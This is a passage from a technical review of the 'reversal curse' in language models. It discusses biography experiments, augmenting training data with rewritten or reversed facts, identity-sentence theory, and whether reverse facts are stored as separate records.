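Accuracy on reverse questions, which Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search, stayed near zero in all sixteen versions. The ten kinds of reverse question had clues ranging from a birth date alone to all six attributes. The easiest kind included all six attributes and required only a first name, one of 400 in the dataset. Models failed even this, and mixing the practice questions in with the biographies from the start did not help. Larger GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, trained on data with up to five million people, failed too.

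Shuffling a biography's sentences reorders the attributes, but the first sentence still opens with the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore wrote four more versions that delayed the name. In one, a biography starts "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gives the name in the second sentence. In others, the name comes in the third sentence, or at the end after all the attributes. Only these versions raised accuracy on reverse questions. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that the questions are then no longer inverse search, because the text already gives the facts in the same order as the question, though that is the aim when the rewriting is used as a remedy.

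The position of the name determines which attributes the model can learn to predict it from. If the name comes in the second sentence, only the birth date precedes it. The dataset has 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, which means many people share a date, and even a perfect search by date would pick the right person only about half the time. Putting the name last lets the model learn to predict it from all six attributes together.

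### A name that has already appeared

Accuracy on reverse questions remained near zero for the eight of the sixteen versions that repeat the full name in every sentence, although these versions look as if they should have worked. The second sentence of a biography may read "Anya Briar Forger spent her early years in Princeton", so the name appears again after the birth date. The model then has to predict the source (the name) with the target (the birth date) in its context, as in a reversed copy.

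The likely reason is that the model can copy the name, which is already in the context by the second sentence. Copying it is much easier than recalling it from a date. The model soon predicts the repeated name almost perfectly, so it has hardly any error left to learn from about the link between date and name. This fits the condition Allen-Zhu and Li state, that some attributes must come before the *first* appearance of the name.

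Berglund and colleagues note that ordinary documents often state a fact in both orders. A text might introduce Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space, then begin the next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". Counting such sentences would overstate how much reverse training a corpus provides. A restatement is probably most useful in a separate training example, or at least before the original.

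### Line numbers as an indirect route

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a case in which added text helps without reversing anything. In 2023, they asked GPT-4 for the sentence before or after a given sentence in *Pride and Prejudice*. It gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. But it could often find the previous verse in the Bible by writing out the steps: recalling the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the new number.

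Both recalls follow the order of the training text, provided that the number comes after the verse in some texts and before it in others. The web has plenty of both kinds of text for the Bible. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents to make the same two recalls possible. Line numbers would suit texts with a fixed sequence, such as laws or lyrics, but they offer no obvious way to recall a son's name from his mother's.

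### Having a language model write the reversals

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could use a "rewrite" prompt to add reversed facts to real training text. Lampinen and colleagues tested a method of this kind. A model that cannot reverse a fact stored in its weights can easily reverse one in its prompt by using the information there (in-context learning). The researchers therefore had a language model draw inferences from training text in its prompt, added these inferences to the training data and finetuned on the result. Their main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

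The first of their two main prompts works on one sentence at a time. It instructs the model to rephrase the sentence and write new statements that follow from it alone, whether or not the things in it exist. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the model should derive from "trillips are taller than zax" that trillips have greater height than zax, that zax are shorter than trillips, and that zax have lower heights than trillips. The other starts from "Engineering is simpler than science". Of the six inferences in the two examples, three swap the order of the entities and three keep it. The reversals also change the relation where necessary, such as from "taller" to "shorter".

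The second prompt contains the entire training set, followed by one document from it. The model has to infer what that document implies in combination with all the others, and state those implications as explicitly as it can in the style of the sources. This can produce facts that no single sentence implies. However, it scales poorly, because processing N documents means reading all N documents N times, unless the system can reuse its work on the shared part. The whole set also has to fit in the model's context, which is feasible for the 2,200 short articles in the largest of their factual datasets but not for a pre-training corpus.

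An ablation compared the two prompts with a third, which worked on one document at a time without the rest of the dataset. All three improved on finetuning without augmentation. The whole-dataset prompt generally performed best, but the differences were small and the ranking varied by question type. The sentence prompt is enough for simple reversals.

### Splitting the augmented text

Lampinen and colleagues found that augmentation worked better when they split each document into sentences and made every sentence a separate training example, even after they accounted for dataset size and the number of training steps. They tried independent splitting, which trains on each sentence alone, and cumulative splitting, which trains on each sentence together with all those before it. Their main experiments used independent splitting.

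They suggest that a model learns less from a statement if the context already makes it likely. This is the same difficulty as with the repeated names. If "trillips are taller than zax" and "zax are shorter than trillips" are in the same example, the model can complete the second sentence by looking back at the first. If they are in separate examples, it has to use its weights to get from "zax" to "trillips".

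Without augmentation, splitting sometimes lowered scores on the semantic hierarchy described below, so the researchers left those documents whole for the plain finetuning baseline. (One chart caption in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but the main text and the choice of baseline are consistent with this account.) Splitting therefore seems useful mainly when the text contains several versions of the same fact.

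### Fictitious celebrities and scores below chance

The first test used the fictitious celebrities from the original reversal-curse experiments. In the training set, one group of celebrities appeared with the name before the description, and another group appeared in both orders, in separate examples. The model then had to name celebrities in the first group from their descriptions.

The researchers computed the probability the model assigned to each of four names as a continuation, one of them correct, and took the most probable as its answer. Guessing would score 25%. The four names did not appear in the prompt, so the model could not work forwards from each option, as it can in an ordinary multiple-choice question. In that respect, the test does measure recall from target to source. But it is easier than having to write the name, because the correct name only has to be more probable than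 three others.

The model finetuned without augmented data scored close to zero, far below chance. With augmented data, it scored near the maximum, as did the original model with the whole training set in its prompt. A model with neither finetuning nor the facts in its prompt scored near 25%, which shows that the names could not be guessed.

The model scored near zero because of which names it had practised writing, not because it had learned something false. Finetuning taught it to write names after descriptions only for the celebrities shown in both orders, never for those in the test group. Lampinen and colleagues found that the model always preferred the names it had practised, regardless of the description. If half of the wrong options came from the practised group, seven in eight questions would have at least one practised name among the three wrong options. The model would get all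 of these wrong, and random guesses on the remaining eighth would bring its score to about 3%.

Berglund and colleagues included facts stated in both orders to help models generalise, but these facts worsened the score in this test. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a later study with the same celebrities, has the model practise writing randomly chosen names from the dataset without a cue. This should reduce the bias because the model gets some practice at producing every name, but it doesn't teach the model which description belongs to which name.

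The near-perfect score with augmented data is hard to compare with the 85% to 99% that Golovneva and colleagues reached on the same kind of question, because their models had to generate the name. The test by Lampinen and colleagues also covers only names. Descriptions were harder than names for mechanical reversal. A written-out sentence such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" should work well for them because it keeps the description readable, but the celebrity test does not measure this.

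### Comparisons between nonsense words

The second test used made-up nouns so that the model could not rely on familiar words. Its training set had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which used 28 adjectives in total. Each comparison appeared in ten examples with different opening phrases. The model then had to prefer, for example, "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp", so random guessing would score 50%.

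Both options contain both nonsense words, so the model only needs to know which way the comparison goes, not produce "femp" from "glon". Putting the training set in the prompt worked better than plain finetuning, though by a smaller margin than with the celebrities, and augmented finetuning did better still. This is unsurprising, since a model given the sentence prompt can easily generate the statement that the test later uses.

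Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. When they tested this by replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the full dataset in the prompt fell considerably. The sentence prompt probably suffers less because the model has to reverse only one statement. This may be why a model finetuned on inferences from the sentence prompt can outperform one that has to find the right fact among a thousand examples.

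### Reversals inside a connected body of facts

The third test used a real-world hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations. Nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". The training text was 2,200 short articles in varied styles, along with some questions and answers. If an article stated that gruds are a type of abmes, a reversal question tested whether the model could infer that abmes include gruds. Wrong options were true of some other category in the dataset, so the model could not rely on choosing whatever sounded most familiar.

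Here plain finetuning scored above chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to other facts that point to the same conclusion. Suppose the training text contains "birds include eagles" and the test is whether eagles are a type of bird. If the text also mentions that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles to wings and wings to birds without reversing the original statement. This association is not a valid deduction, since bats have wings too, but it is often enough to choose the right option.

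So a connected set of facts can hide the reversal curse without removing it, and a fair test has to rule out other ways of reaching the answer. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* uses the celebrity descriptions partly because a model can find the answer only by inverting the training statement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that connected facts can also help a model overcome the curse. They trained models from scratch on artificial networks of relations and found that the models could infer reverse facts they had never seen. They link this ability to a regular structure in how the models represent relations. A model is unlikely to develop such a structure from text in which each fact stands alone, like the celebrity descriptions.

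In the hierarchy, augmentation still worked substantially better than plain finetuning, and often better than putting the facts in the prompt. It even improved answers to rephrased questions in the original direction, whereas SPT improved reverse recall but lost some forward recall. The results held for a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, but no models from other developers were tested.

Some questions remained hard with every method. When the only fact in the training text about a category was its parent category, models had trouble with the conclusions that follow from it. Putting the text in the prompt barely helped either. A model that cannot draw an inference from facts in its prompt is unlikely to write that inference into its own training data, so such augmentation can teach only the inferences that the writing model already makes.

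### General implications and swapped questions

The wording of the prompt seems to matter. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) also trains a model on implications written by a language model, but its prompt came from a different task and was not designed for reversals. Training on the implications substantially raised reverse accuracy on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", but the paper describes the benchmark as "far from solved". A general request for implications may produce many that keep the original order. The examples in the prompt by Lampinen and colleagues show the model directly that it can write reversals.

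Lu, Jin and colleagues (2024) present a method called PORE in *Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs*. It adds questions and answers that keep a fact's meaning but swap the order of its entities. It also adds data that interleaves the two entities and their relations, to train the model to reason from a relation to its inverse. The method favours facts that the model already knows well.

There is a clear reason to expect the swapped questions to work, because they make the model produce the source as an answer. The reason for the relationship data is less clear, at least for common relations, since Guo and colleagues found that changing the relation word had a negligible effect on accuracy if the names kept their order. Practice with inverse relations might matter more for unusual ones. Selecting well-known facts also has a limitation, because the facts that most need a reversal rarely appear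 in the training text.

### Written-out and mechanical reversal compared

A written-out reversal is normal text, so the model does not have to transfer what it learned from scrambled sentences to ordinary questions, and it needs no markers for reversed sentences. The wording can also express the correct inverse relation, which avoids confusing "likes" with "is liked by". Names and long descriptions stay intact without a name detector.

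The cost is higher, mainly because the writing model tends to produce more text. By the estimate used earlier, a model takes about two operations per parameter to read or write a token and six to train on one. Suppose that the same model writes the restatements and trains on them, and that it writes r new tokens for each original token. The total per parameter and original token is then

C = 2 + 2r + 6 + 6r = 8(1 + r)

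Training on the original text alone takes 6, and adding a mechanically reversed copy takes 12. One restatement of the same length takes 16, only a third more than mechanical reversal. But in the trillips example, a five-word statement leads to 17 words of inferences. At that rate, r is 3.4 and C is about 35, nearly three times the figure for mechanical reversal. The instructions and examples in the sentence prompt add about 100 words for each sentence, unless the system processes them once and reuses the result.

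A writing model can also introduce errors. From "A is B's child", it might infer that B is A's father, when B could be the mother. From a sentence about Agostino Magliani's birth in Laurino, it might write that the person born in Laurino is Agostino Magliani, as if no one else had been born there. A program that reverses word order makes neither mistake. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) tested rewritten documents in the further pre-training of Portuguese models and found that rewriting sometimes slightly lowered scores on general knowledge. It suggests that rewriting occasionally distorts facts. The study did not test reversals, but rewriting a sentence to reverse its relation seems at least as error-prone as changing only its style.

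Someone also has to decide which reversals to write. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes remedies of this kind as putting the reverse version of each piece of knowledge back into the model. This is simple when a sentence links two entities, but a biography with a name and six attributes contains 21 pairs of items, and each appears in only one order in the original text. A mechanically reversed copy supplies the missing order for all 21, because it reverses the whole sequence. A written reversal covers only the pairs its writer chose. Moving the name to the end supplies the six that involve the name, which are probably the ones people ask about. It doesn't cover questions that link one attribute to another, such as who employs most graduates of a given university.

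*DiffER* (2026) studies the reversal curse in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. It argues that augmentation can fix specific cases but is not robust for unseen relations or complex combinations of facts. It cites the influence-function work by Grosse and colleagues for this claim, but that work predates the augmentation methods and did not test them. The results on facts shown in both orders support the claim better, because reversing some facts did not help with the others.

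We don't know which method restores more reverse recall. Lampinen and colleagues cite reverse training as a hard-coded form of augmentation but did not run it on their datasets, and the two groups used different models and scoring. When the facts are few and important, as in finetuning on a company's records, writing out the reversals takes little extra work and someone can check them. For a trillion tokens of web text, mechanical reversal is much easier to apply.

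### Reverse recall in recent work on rewriting

Developers increasingly rewrite training text for other reasons, such as improving its quality or getting more out of a small corpus. Such rewriting could also reduce the reversal curse if some rewritten sentences happen to put the target first. Recent studies do not show whether it does. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* evaluates its models on 44 tasks from one general Portuguese benchmark, which does not compare the two directions of a fact.

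*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) is more relevant here because it is about teaching a model the contents of particular documents. It reports that adding more synthetic text brings diminishing returns, probably because the rewritten documents are too similar. Methods that restate a document in different styles repeat the same topics. Another method, which builds each new document around chosen entities, covers more topics but in a uniform style. The problem may become serious once the synthetic text is more than 100 times as long as the original.

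Its solution is to give the writing model a specific question along with the document and ask for a text that would help answer it. With this change and other synthetic data in the mix, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of text by the same factor. The main result is for overall accuracy, not for reverse questions, but a developer could easily adapt the method by including reverse questions among those that guide the rewriting. A document written to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" would probably start from the mother. Entity-based rewriting might have a similar effect when the chosen entity is the target of a fact.

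### Reverse training for coreference

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, applied the idea to a task that does not involve stored facts. Coreference resolution means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, such as "the parishioner" and a later "he". Usually the model gets the later expression and has to find an earlier one. Gan and colleagues added training questions in which the model gets the earlier expression and has to find a later one, and others in which it lists the expressions that refer to nothing earlier.

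They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with and without the extra questions. The scores measure, from 0 to 100, how well the model grouped the expressions. LIGHT contains text from a fantasy game, Penn Treebank contains news, TRAINS contains dialogues, and OntoNotes is a large mixed collection.

| Dataset | Llama, standard | Llama, with reversed questions | Qwen, standard | Qwen, with reversed questions |
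|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 84.02 | 85.77 | 82.48 | 86.35 |
| Penn Treebank | 83.83 | 86.86 | 84.22 | 85.98 |
| TRAINS | 78.63 | 79.20 | 78.14 | 79.54 |
| OntoNotes | 82.86 | 81.23 | – | – |

Scores rose on the three smaller datasets and fell on OntoNotes, which has by far the most training examples. Gan and colleagues infer that reversed questions help mainly when data is scarce. Part of the gain may come from having more examples to train on. The test sets for the three smaller datasets also had only four or five documents each.

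The OntoNotes score recovered when the researchers also trained the model to name two related expressions instead of one and combined its answers from both directions. If the forward answer links a pronoun to one person and the backward answers link it to another, combining them can correct the mistake. With these additions, Llama reached 83.04, slightly above the standard 82.86.

In all of these tests, the relevant text is in the prompt, and language models have little trouble reversing a statement they are given there. The gains therefore come from extra practice and from checking one answer against another. They provide no evidence about how well a model recalls facts from its weights.

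## Adding identity sentences instead of reversed facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The remedies described so far all give the model some text in which the source comes after the target, but this one does not. A model with a version of these sentences in its finetuning data answered about half of the reverse questions. An earlier mathematical analysis had suggested that this would not work.

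### Two separate weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, first studied a model with a single weight matrix, Θ. Each token is a vector, and the score for token y after token x is xᵀΘy. If every token has its own coordinate, Θ is a table with a separate score for each ordered pair of tokens, like the one Jeon and colleagues analysed. Training on "Alice, Bob" then raises the score for "Bob" after "Alice" but not the score for "Alice" after "Bob".

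The token vectors in real models overlap, so a change to one score can affect the other, but the effect is small. The main part of the update adds a multiple of xyᵀ to Θ. For vectors of length 1, this raises the forward score by that multiple and the reverse score by only (x·y)² times as much. With random vectors of 1,000 coordinates, (x·y)² averages about 0.001. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the losses that follow:

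reverse loss now / reverse loss at start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at start)^ε

The exponent ε can be very small if the vectors have enough coordinates. With ε = 0.01, when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its original value.

The proof holds even when the training data states every other pair in both orders. In this model, learning the pair Carol and Dan in both orders doesn't change the weights that lead from Bob. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer likewise never does better than chance on a reverse answer it wasn't trained on. They then trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. The model did no better than chance on the missing order of those 60, and the scores between the names stayed near zero.

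They also considered two remedies that don't change the training data. The first restricts the weights so that learning a fact always raises the probability of its reverse, but this would require a separate restriction for every relation. The second uses a training loss that treats both directions alike, which might teach the model "tall is John" from "John is tall". They concluded that a model may need to see B after A in the same training sequence before it can predict B from A.

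### A simplification that changes the result

The one-layer analysis merges the value and output matrices, which a transformer keeps separate. The value matrix extracts information from each token, and the output matrix turns it into scores for the next token. Theorists often make this simplification because only the product of the two matrices affects the scores.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this replacement changes what a model learns. Many matrices fit the same training data, and gradient descent favours some of them. With a single merged matrix, it favours the one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), so any entry not needed to fit the training data stays at zero. With two separate matrices, it favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). This norm is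 small when a matrix consists of a few repeated patterns, and repeating a pattern can fill entries that were not needed to fit the training data.

Their test used facts that imply other facts. For example, living in Paris might imply speaking French. Each of 20 such rules applied to four subjects, and the training data stated the implied fact for only one of the four. Both versions of a one-layer model fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the implied facts for the other three subjects.

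### Two couples in one matrix

Ma and colleagues apply this idea to reversal. Suppose the training facts are "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The product of the two matrices has a column for each word in the prompt and a row for each possible answer. The model adds the name's column to the relation's column and outputs the answer with the highest total. The column for "wife" is the "husband" column with its signs reversed, and the column for "name" is all zeros.

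When the two forward facts are the only training data, the matrix below has the smallest nuclear norm. Its scale is set by requiring each trained answer to score at least 1 higher than every other answer.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
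| Dan | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The forward block, at the lower left, links each woman to her husband. The reverse block, which contains the scores for Alice and Carol in the columns for Bob and Dan, is all zeros. For the question "Who is Bob's wife?", Alice and Carol both score 0.17, while the two men score −0.17. These scores narrow the answer to the women but don't identify which one is Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues prove that this tie occurs whenever there are two or more couples.

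Adding an identity sentence for each of the four people gives a different matrix:

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

When asked who Bob's wife is, the model now scores Alice at 0.86, Carol at 0.42, Bob at −0.14 and Dan at −1.14. It answers correctly, although no training sentence went from Bob to Alice.

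To see why, take the difference between the matching and non-matching scores in each block. Call it l in the forward block, g in the reverse block, and f and m in the two blocks that link women to women and men to men. These differences contribute the following amount to the nuclear norm:

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

Forward facts require l to be at least 1 and leave f and m at 0. The contribution is then 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. Identity sentences also require f and m to be at least 1, and with f, l and m all at 1 the contribution becomes √(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|). This is 2.24 when the reverse block is empty (g = 0) but only 2 when g = 1, because four equal entries form a single pattern. The contribution from the rest of the matrix, which separates the women from the men, increases as g grows, and the best compromise for two couples is g = 0.44.

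Identity sentences would not help the merged model. Its Frobenius norm depends on √(3 + g²), which is smallest at g = 0, so Alice and Carol would still tie.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a one-layer model in which every name is a single token with its own coordinate, and each person has exactly one partner. The model always gives equal attention to the name and the relation, and its value and output matrices are wide enough not to restrict their product. The theorem also assumes that training takes very small steps, that the loss falls below 1 at some point, and that the minimisation has a single best solution. The result describes the direction the weights approach after unlimited training.

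The strongest assumption is that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband". This builds the inverse relation into the model from the start, so it only has to learn who is married to whom. Ma and colleagues present this as an idealisation of what pre-training teaches, since word vectors often represent relations as directions. That seems reasonable for marriage and parenthood, but less so for a relation that rarely appears in the pre-training data.

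They checked the theorem on ten pairs, using a one-layer model that met its assumptions. With forward facts alone, reverse performance stayed close to its starting level. With identity sentences added, the model answered every reverse question correctly, and its weights had the predicted pattern.

### Finetuning a pre-trained model

The larger experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pre-trained model with about 1 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues paired real first names at random to make 100 married couples, and did the same for parents and children. For each couple, the training data had three kinds of question and answer:

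- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

In the test, the model had to name the wife of a given man, such as Bob. It answered nearly 50% of these questions correctly, and about the same share of questions about parents and children. After training on forward facts alone, it scored about zero. Each result comes from three runs. Ma and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR website gives 40% instead of 50%. Training also gave the model practice at writing the wives' names, but picking one of the 100 wives at random would be right only 1% of the time.

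None of the 100 couples appeared in the reverse order, unlike in the experiments where researchers reversed some facts and hoped the model would learn to reverse the rest. This qualifies the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that the source must be something the model learns to predict. The model does learn to predict Alice during training, but never from a question that contains Bob's name.

The second sentence is still close to a reversed fact. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is the tested statement, "The wife of Bob is Alice", with Bob's name replaced by a description. The model also learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" refer to the same person, so it can apply to Bob what it learned about Alice's husband. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, this is equivalent to the kind of inference Huang and colleagues studied.

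### Wording, repetition and weight decay

When Ma and colleagues replaced the sentence about Alice's husband with the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice", the pre-trained model never learned to answer the reverse questions. Under the theorem, the two wordings are equivalent only if the vector for "name" lies exactly halfway between those for "husband" and "wife". There is no particular reason for the vectors in a pre-trained model to be arranged this way, which may explain the failure. The longer sentence contains both relation words, so it does not depend on the word "name" to cancel them out.

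Repeating the forward facts also improved reverse recall, which was highest with six copies of each fact. Ma and colleagues conclude that the forward facts should supply most of the training signal and that the identity sentences should supplement them.

The model tended strongly to copy the name in the question. The sentence about Alice's husband mentions Alice and has Alice as its answer, so copying is the easiest way to get it right. When asked for Bob's wife, the model soon answered "Bob" almost every time. This error fell to about 10% of answers within 200 training steps and then slowly rose again. With the simpler identity sentences, it reached about 60%. Ma and colleagues call this shortcut the main obstacle to a perfect score.

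The results also depend on weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training and favours a small nuclear norm. Reverse recall was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 50% at 0.20, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Many developers use 0.1, which is below the tested range. Ma and colleagues used the best-scoring value, 0.30, in their main experiment, so the 50% reported there is probably somewhat optimistic for a developer who cannot tune weight decay on the reverse questions.

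### Longer names and other relations

Reverse recall fell sharply as names got longer. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were numbers that took one token each, about 50% for two-token names such as "Sophia", and 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". Most full names are longer than that. The identity sentences keep names in their normal order, so the cause cannot be the backwards spelling that makes token reversal fail. The theorem covers only one-token names, and Ma and colleagues leave the gap as an open question. Entity-preserving reversal reached 100% on made-up names of five tokens.

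An identity sentence can also imply something false. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" adds nothing if each person has one spouse, but "The child of Alice's mother is Alice" is misleading if Alice has a brother. The experiment avoided this by giving every parent one child. Huang and colleagues found that the same kind of inference also produces false conclusions. They taught five pre-trained models arbitrary pairings, such as a country and a programming language, and the models often applied these to new people as if one item in the pair implied the other.

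Forward recall probably does not decline much, since the model fitted its whole training set, including the forward facts. But Ma and colleagues report no tests of general ability after finetuning, so the effect of the repeated sentences and high weight decay on other tasks is unknown. Identity sentences also save little effort in practice. Anyone who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" from the original fact could just as easily write "The wife of Bob is Alice", and the direct reversal does not require eight training examples per couple.

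### Evidence from two-step questions

No other group appears to have repeated the reversal experiment, and Hanlin Zhu, who led the 2024 analysis, is also an author of the two later Berkeley papers. The closest independent evidence concerns two-step questions. A model may learn that a leads to b and that b leads to c, yet fail to go directly from a to c. To solve this problem, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added identity sentences such as "b leads to b" to the training data, which let small models answer two-step questions they had never seen.

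Their results suggest two limits that may also apply to reversal. When they kept the identity sentences for only some of the middle entities, accuracy closely followed the share kept. The model did not learn a general skill from the sentences, so each fact may need its own identity sentence. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of relations per entity rose from one to nine, although stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the loss. The reversal experiment tested neither limit, because each person had only one relation and all 100 couples had identity sentences.

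Lin and colleagues also suggest that pre-training already gives large models something like identity sentences, because they learn to repeat a name on request. That ability was evidently not enough for Llama to reverse facts, since it scored zero after finetuning on forward facts about ordinary first names.

The order of training may matter too. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved that a simplified transformer can transfer a property from one entity to another if it first learns what the two have in common. If it learns the property first and the resemblance later, it can fit all the training data and still fail to make the inference. If the same holds for the couples, the model must learn that Alice's husband and Bob share a name before, or while, it learns who the husband's wife is. Ma and colleagues trained on all three kinds of sentence together and kept those about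 the same couple in the same batch, so their experiment does not test whether identity sentences would work in a separate stage.

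## Whether the reverse fact is inferred or stored as a second copy

A model trained on reversed or restated text can answer many reverse questions, but a high score doesn't show how it finds the answers. It may store one record of each fact and read it in either direction, or it may store a separate record for each direction, in which case the added text has only given it a second thing to memorise. The difference matters when a fact is added or changed, because separate records would both need updating.

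### What each explanation predicts

Berglund and colleagues point to research that describes the facts in a transformer as directed pairs of keys and values in its feed-forward layers. The key is a pattern of activity that the prompt produces, and the value is a pattern that makes the answer more likely. If k(A) is the key for A and v(B) is the value for B, a layer that has learned "A is B" contains roughly the term

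v(B) k(A)ᵀ

Multiplying the term v(B) k(A)ᵀ by k(A) gives v(B), up to a scale factor, so a prompt about A retrieves B. Multiplying it by k(B) gives almost nothing, because the keys of two unrelated entities are nearly at right angles. To get from B to A, the layer needs another term, v(A) k(B)ᵀ, but forward text provides no training signal for it. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, for example, the reverse block stayed at zero.

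A model could also, in principle, store a fact once and use it in both directions. Suppose it scores a pair of entities by sᵀMo, where s and o are vectors for the entities and M is a matrix for the relation. It can answer the forward question by fixing s and finding the best o, and the reverse question by fixing o and finding the best s. Both searches use the same matrix and vectors, so learning the fact in one direction also teaches the other.

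Both explanations allow high reverse recall for facts that had reversed copies, so the scores in earlier experiments don't show which is correct. If the model stores a single record of each fact and has learned to recall facts in both directions, it should be able to reverse a new fact that it was trained on in only one order, and changing the forward answer should also change the reverse answer. If the records are separate, each direction needs its own training, and one can be missing or wrong while the other is intact.

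Reverse-trained models can find a name from a description in normal word order after seeing the description scrambled, so a second copy of the fact would not be a stored string of words. It is still unclear whether the models could have derived this association from the forward text.

### New facts after reversed pre-training

The most direct evidence about reverse training is that reversed pre-training did not enable a model to reverse new facts. After ordinary finetuning on the fictitious celebrities, Golovneva and colleagues' entity* model scored 78.0% on forward questions when the facts put the name first and 96.3% when they put the description first. It scored 0.0% and 0.3% on the corresponding reverse questions.

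This is what one would expect from separate records, as is the similar failure of models that saw other facts in both orders.

However, this model may never have had much skill to transfer, since most of its reversed text presented names backwards and it could name few real celebrities when given their parents' names. A larger model with better reversed copies might transfer more. Golovneva and colleagues did not report this test for their model pre-trained on random segments, which would have been a useful comparison.

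Reverse-trained models can also write backwards. When Golovneva and colleagues gave one the ending "national anthem of the United States written by Francis Scott Key", it generated the preceding words, "The Star-Spangled Banner is the". A standard model cannot do this. This suggests another test, because a model that held each new fact in a single record might be able to give a celebrity's name when writing backwards even if it fails in normal word order. Nobody seems to have tried this with facts that a model learned only forwards.

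### Searching by birth date

The invented biographies show a different kind of failure, because the model did train on a reversed copy of every fact. After entity-preserving reversal, it gave the right birth date for 100% of the people in the template biographies and found 99.0% of full names when given all six attributes. But it found 0.0% of full names when given only the birth date. No reversal method found more than 0.1% of full names from a birth date in either version of the biographies.

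Shared birthdays explain only part of this, since a perfect search by date would still be right about half the time.

Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after the attributes in a reversed copy, so the model learns to predict it from all of them jointly. Training raises

p(name | date, city, university, subject, employer, workplace)

but does not require p(name | date) to rise. The link is not all-or-nothing, since three attributes were enough for 87.8% of full names on the template biographies. A single attribute is apparently too small a part of the pattern that the model learned to respond to.

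These scores are hard to reconcile with a single two-way record linking Anya Briar Forger to October 2, 1996, because the model always gets from the name to the date but almost never from the date to the name. Separate records explain the gap easily, because the reverse record has a different key, made up of the whole set of attributes. This also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that searching by date starts to work when the training text puts the name directly after the date.

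A masking objective did much better on a smaller version of the task. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 10,000 people to restore hidden tokens, with the hidden share varying at random from almost none to almost all. The model correctly produced 68% of full names from birth dates. Models trained with next-token prediction scored 0%, whether or not their training data included token-reversed copies. All three models scored 100% in the forward direction.

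The masking objective probably succeeded because it sometimes trains the model on exactly this question. Suppose that it hid whole items instead of tokens, each with probability r, and that r was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of hiding the name and the other five attributes while leaving the date visible would be

∫₀¹ r⁶(1 − r) dr = 1/56

The real objective hides tokens one by one, so the pure case is much rarer, though examples that leave a few other words visible should also help. Such rare practice would explain, as Kitouni and colleagues suggest, why reverse recall kept improving for many times the number of passes that forward recall needed to reach 100%. The 68% is therefore not evidence that the model inferred the name from what it learned in the forward direction.

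The version of the task with only 10,000 people is also easier, because fewer of them share a birthday. A perfect search would be right about 93% of the time if the dates cover the same range. Kitouni and colleagues tried only token reversal on this version, so there is no score for entity-preserving reversal.

### A source the model never has to predict

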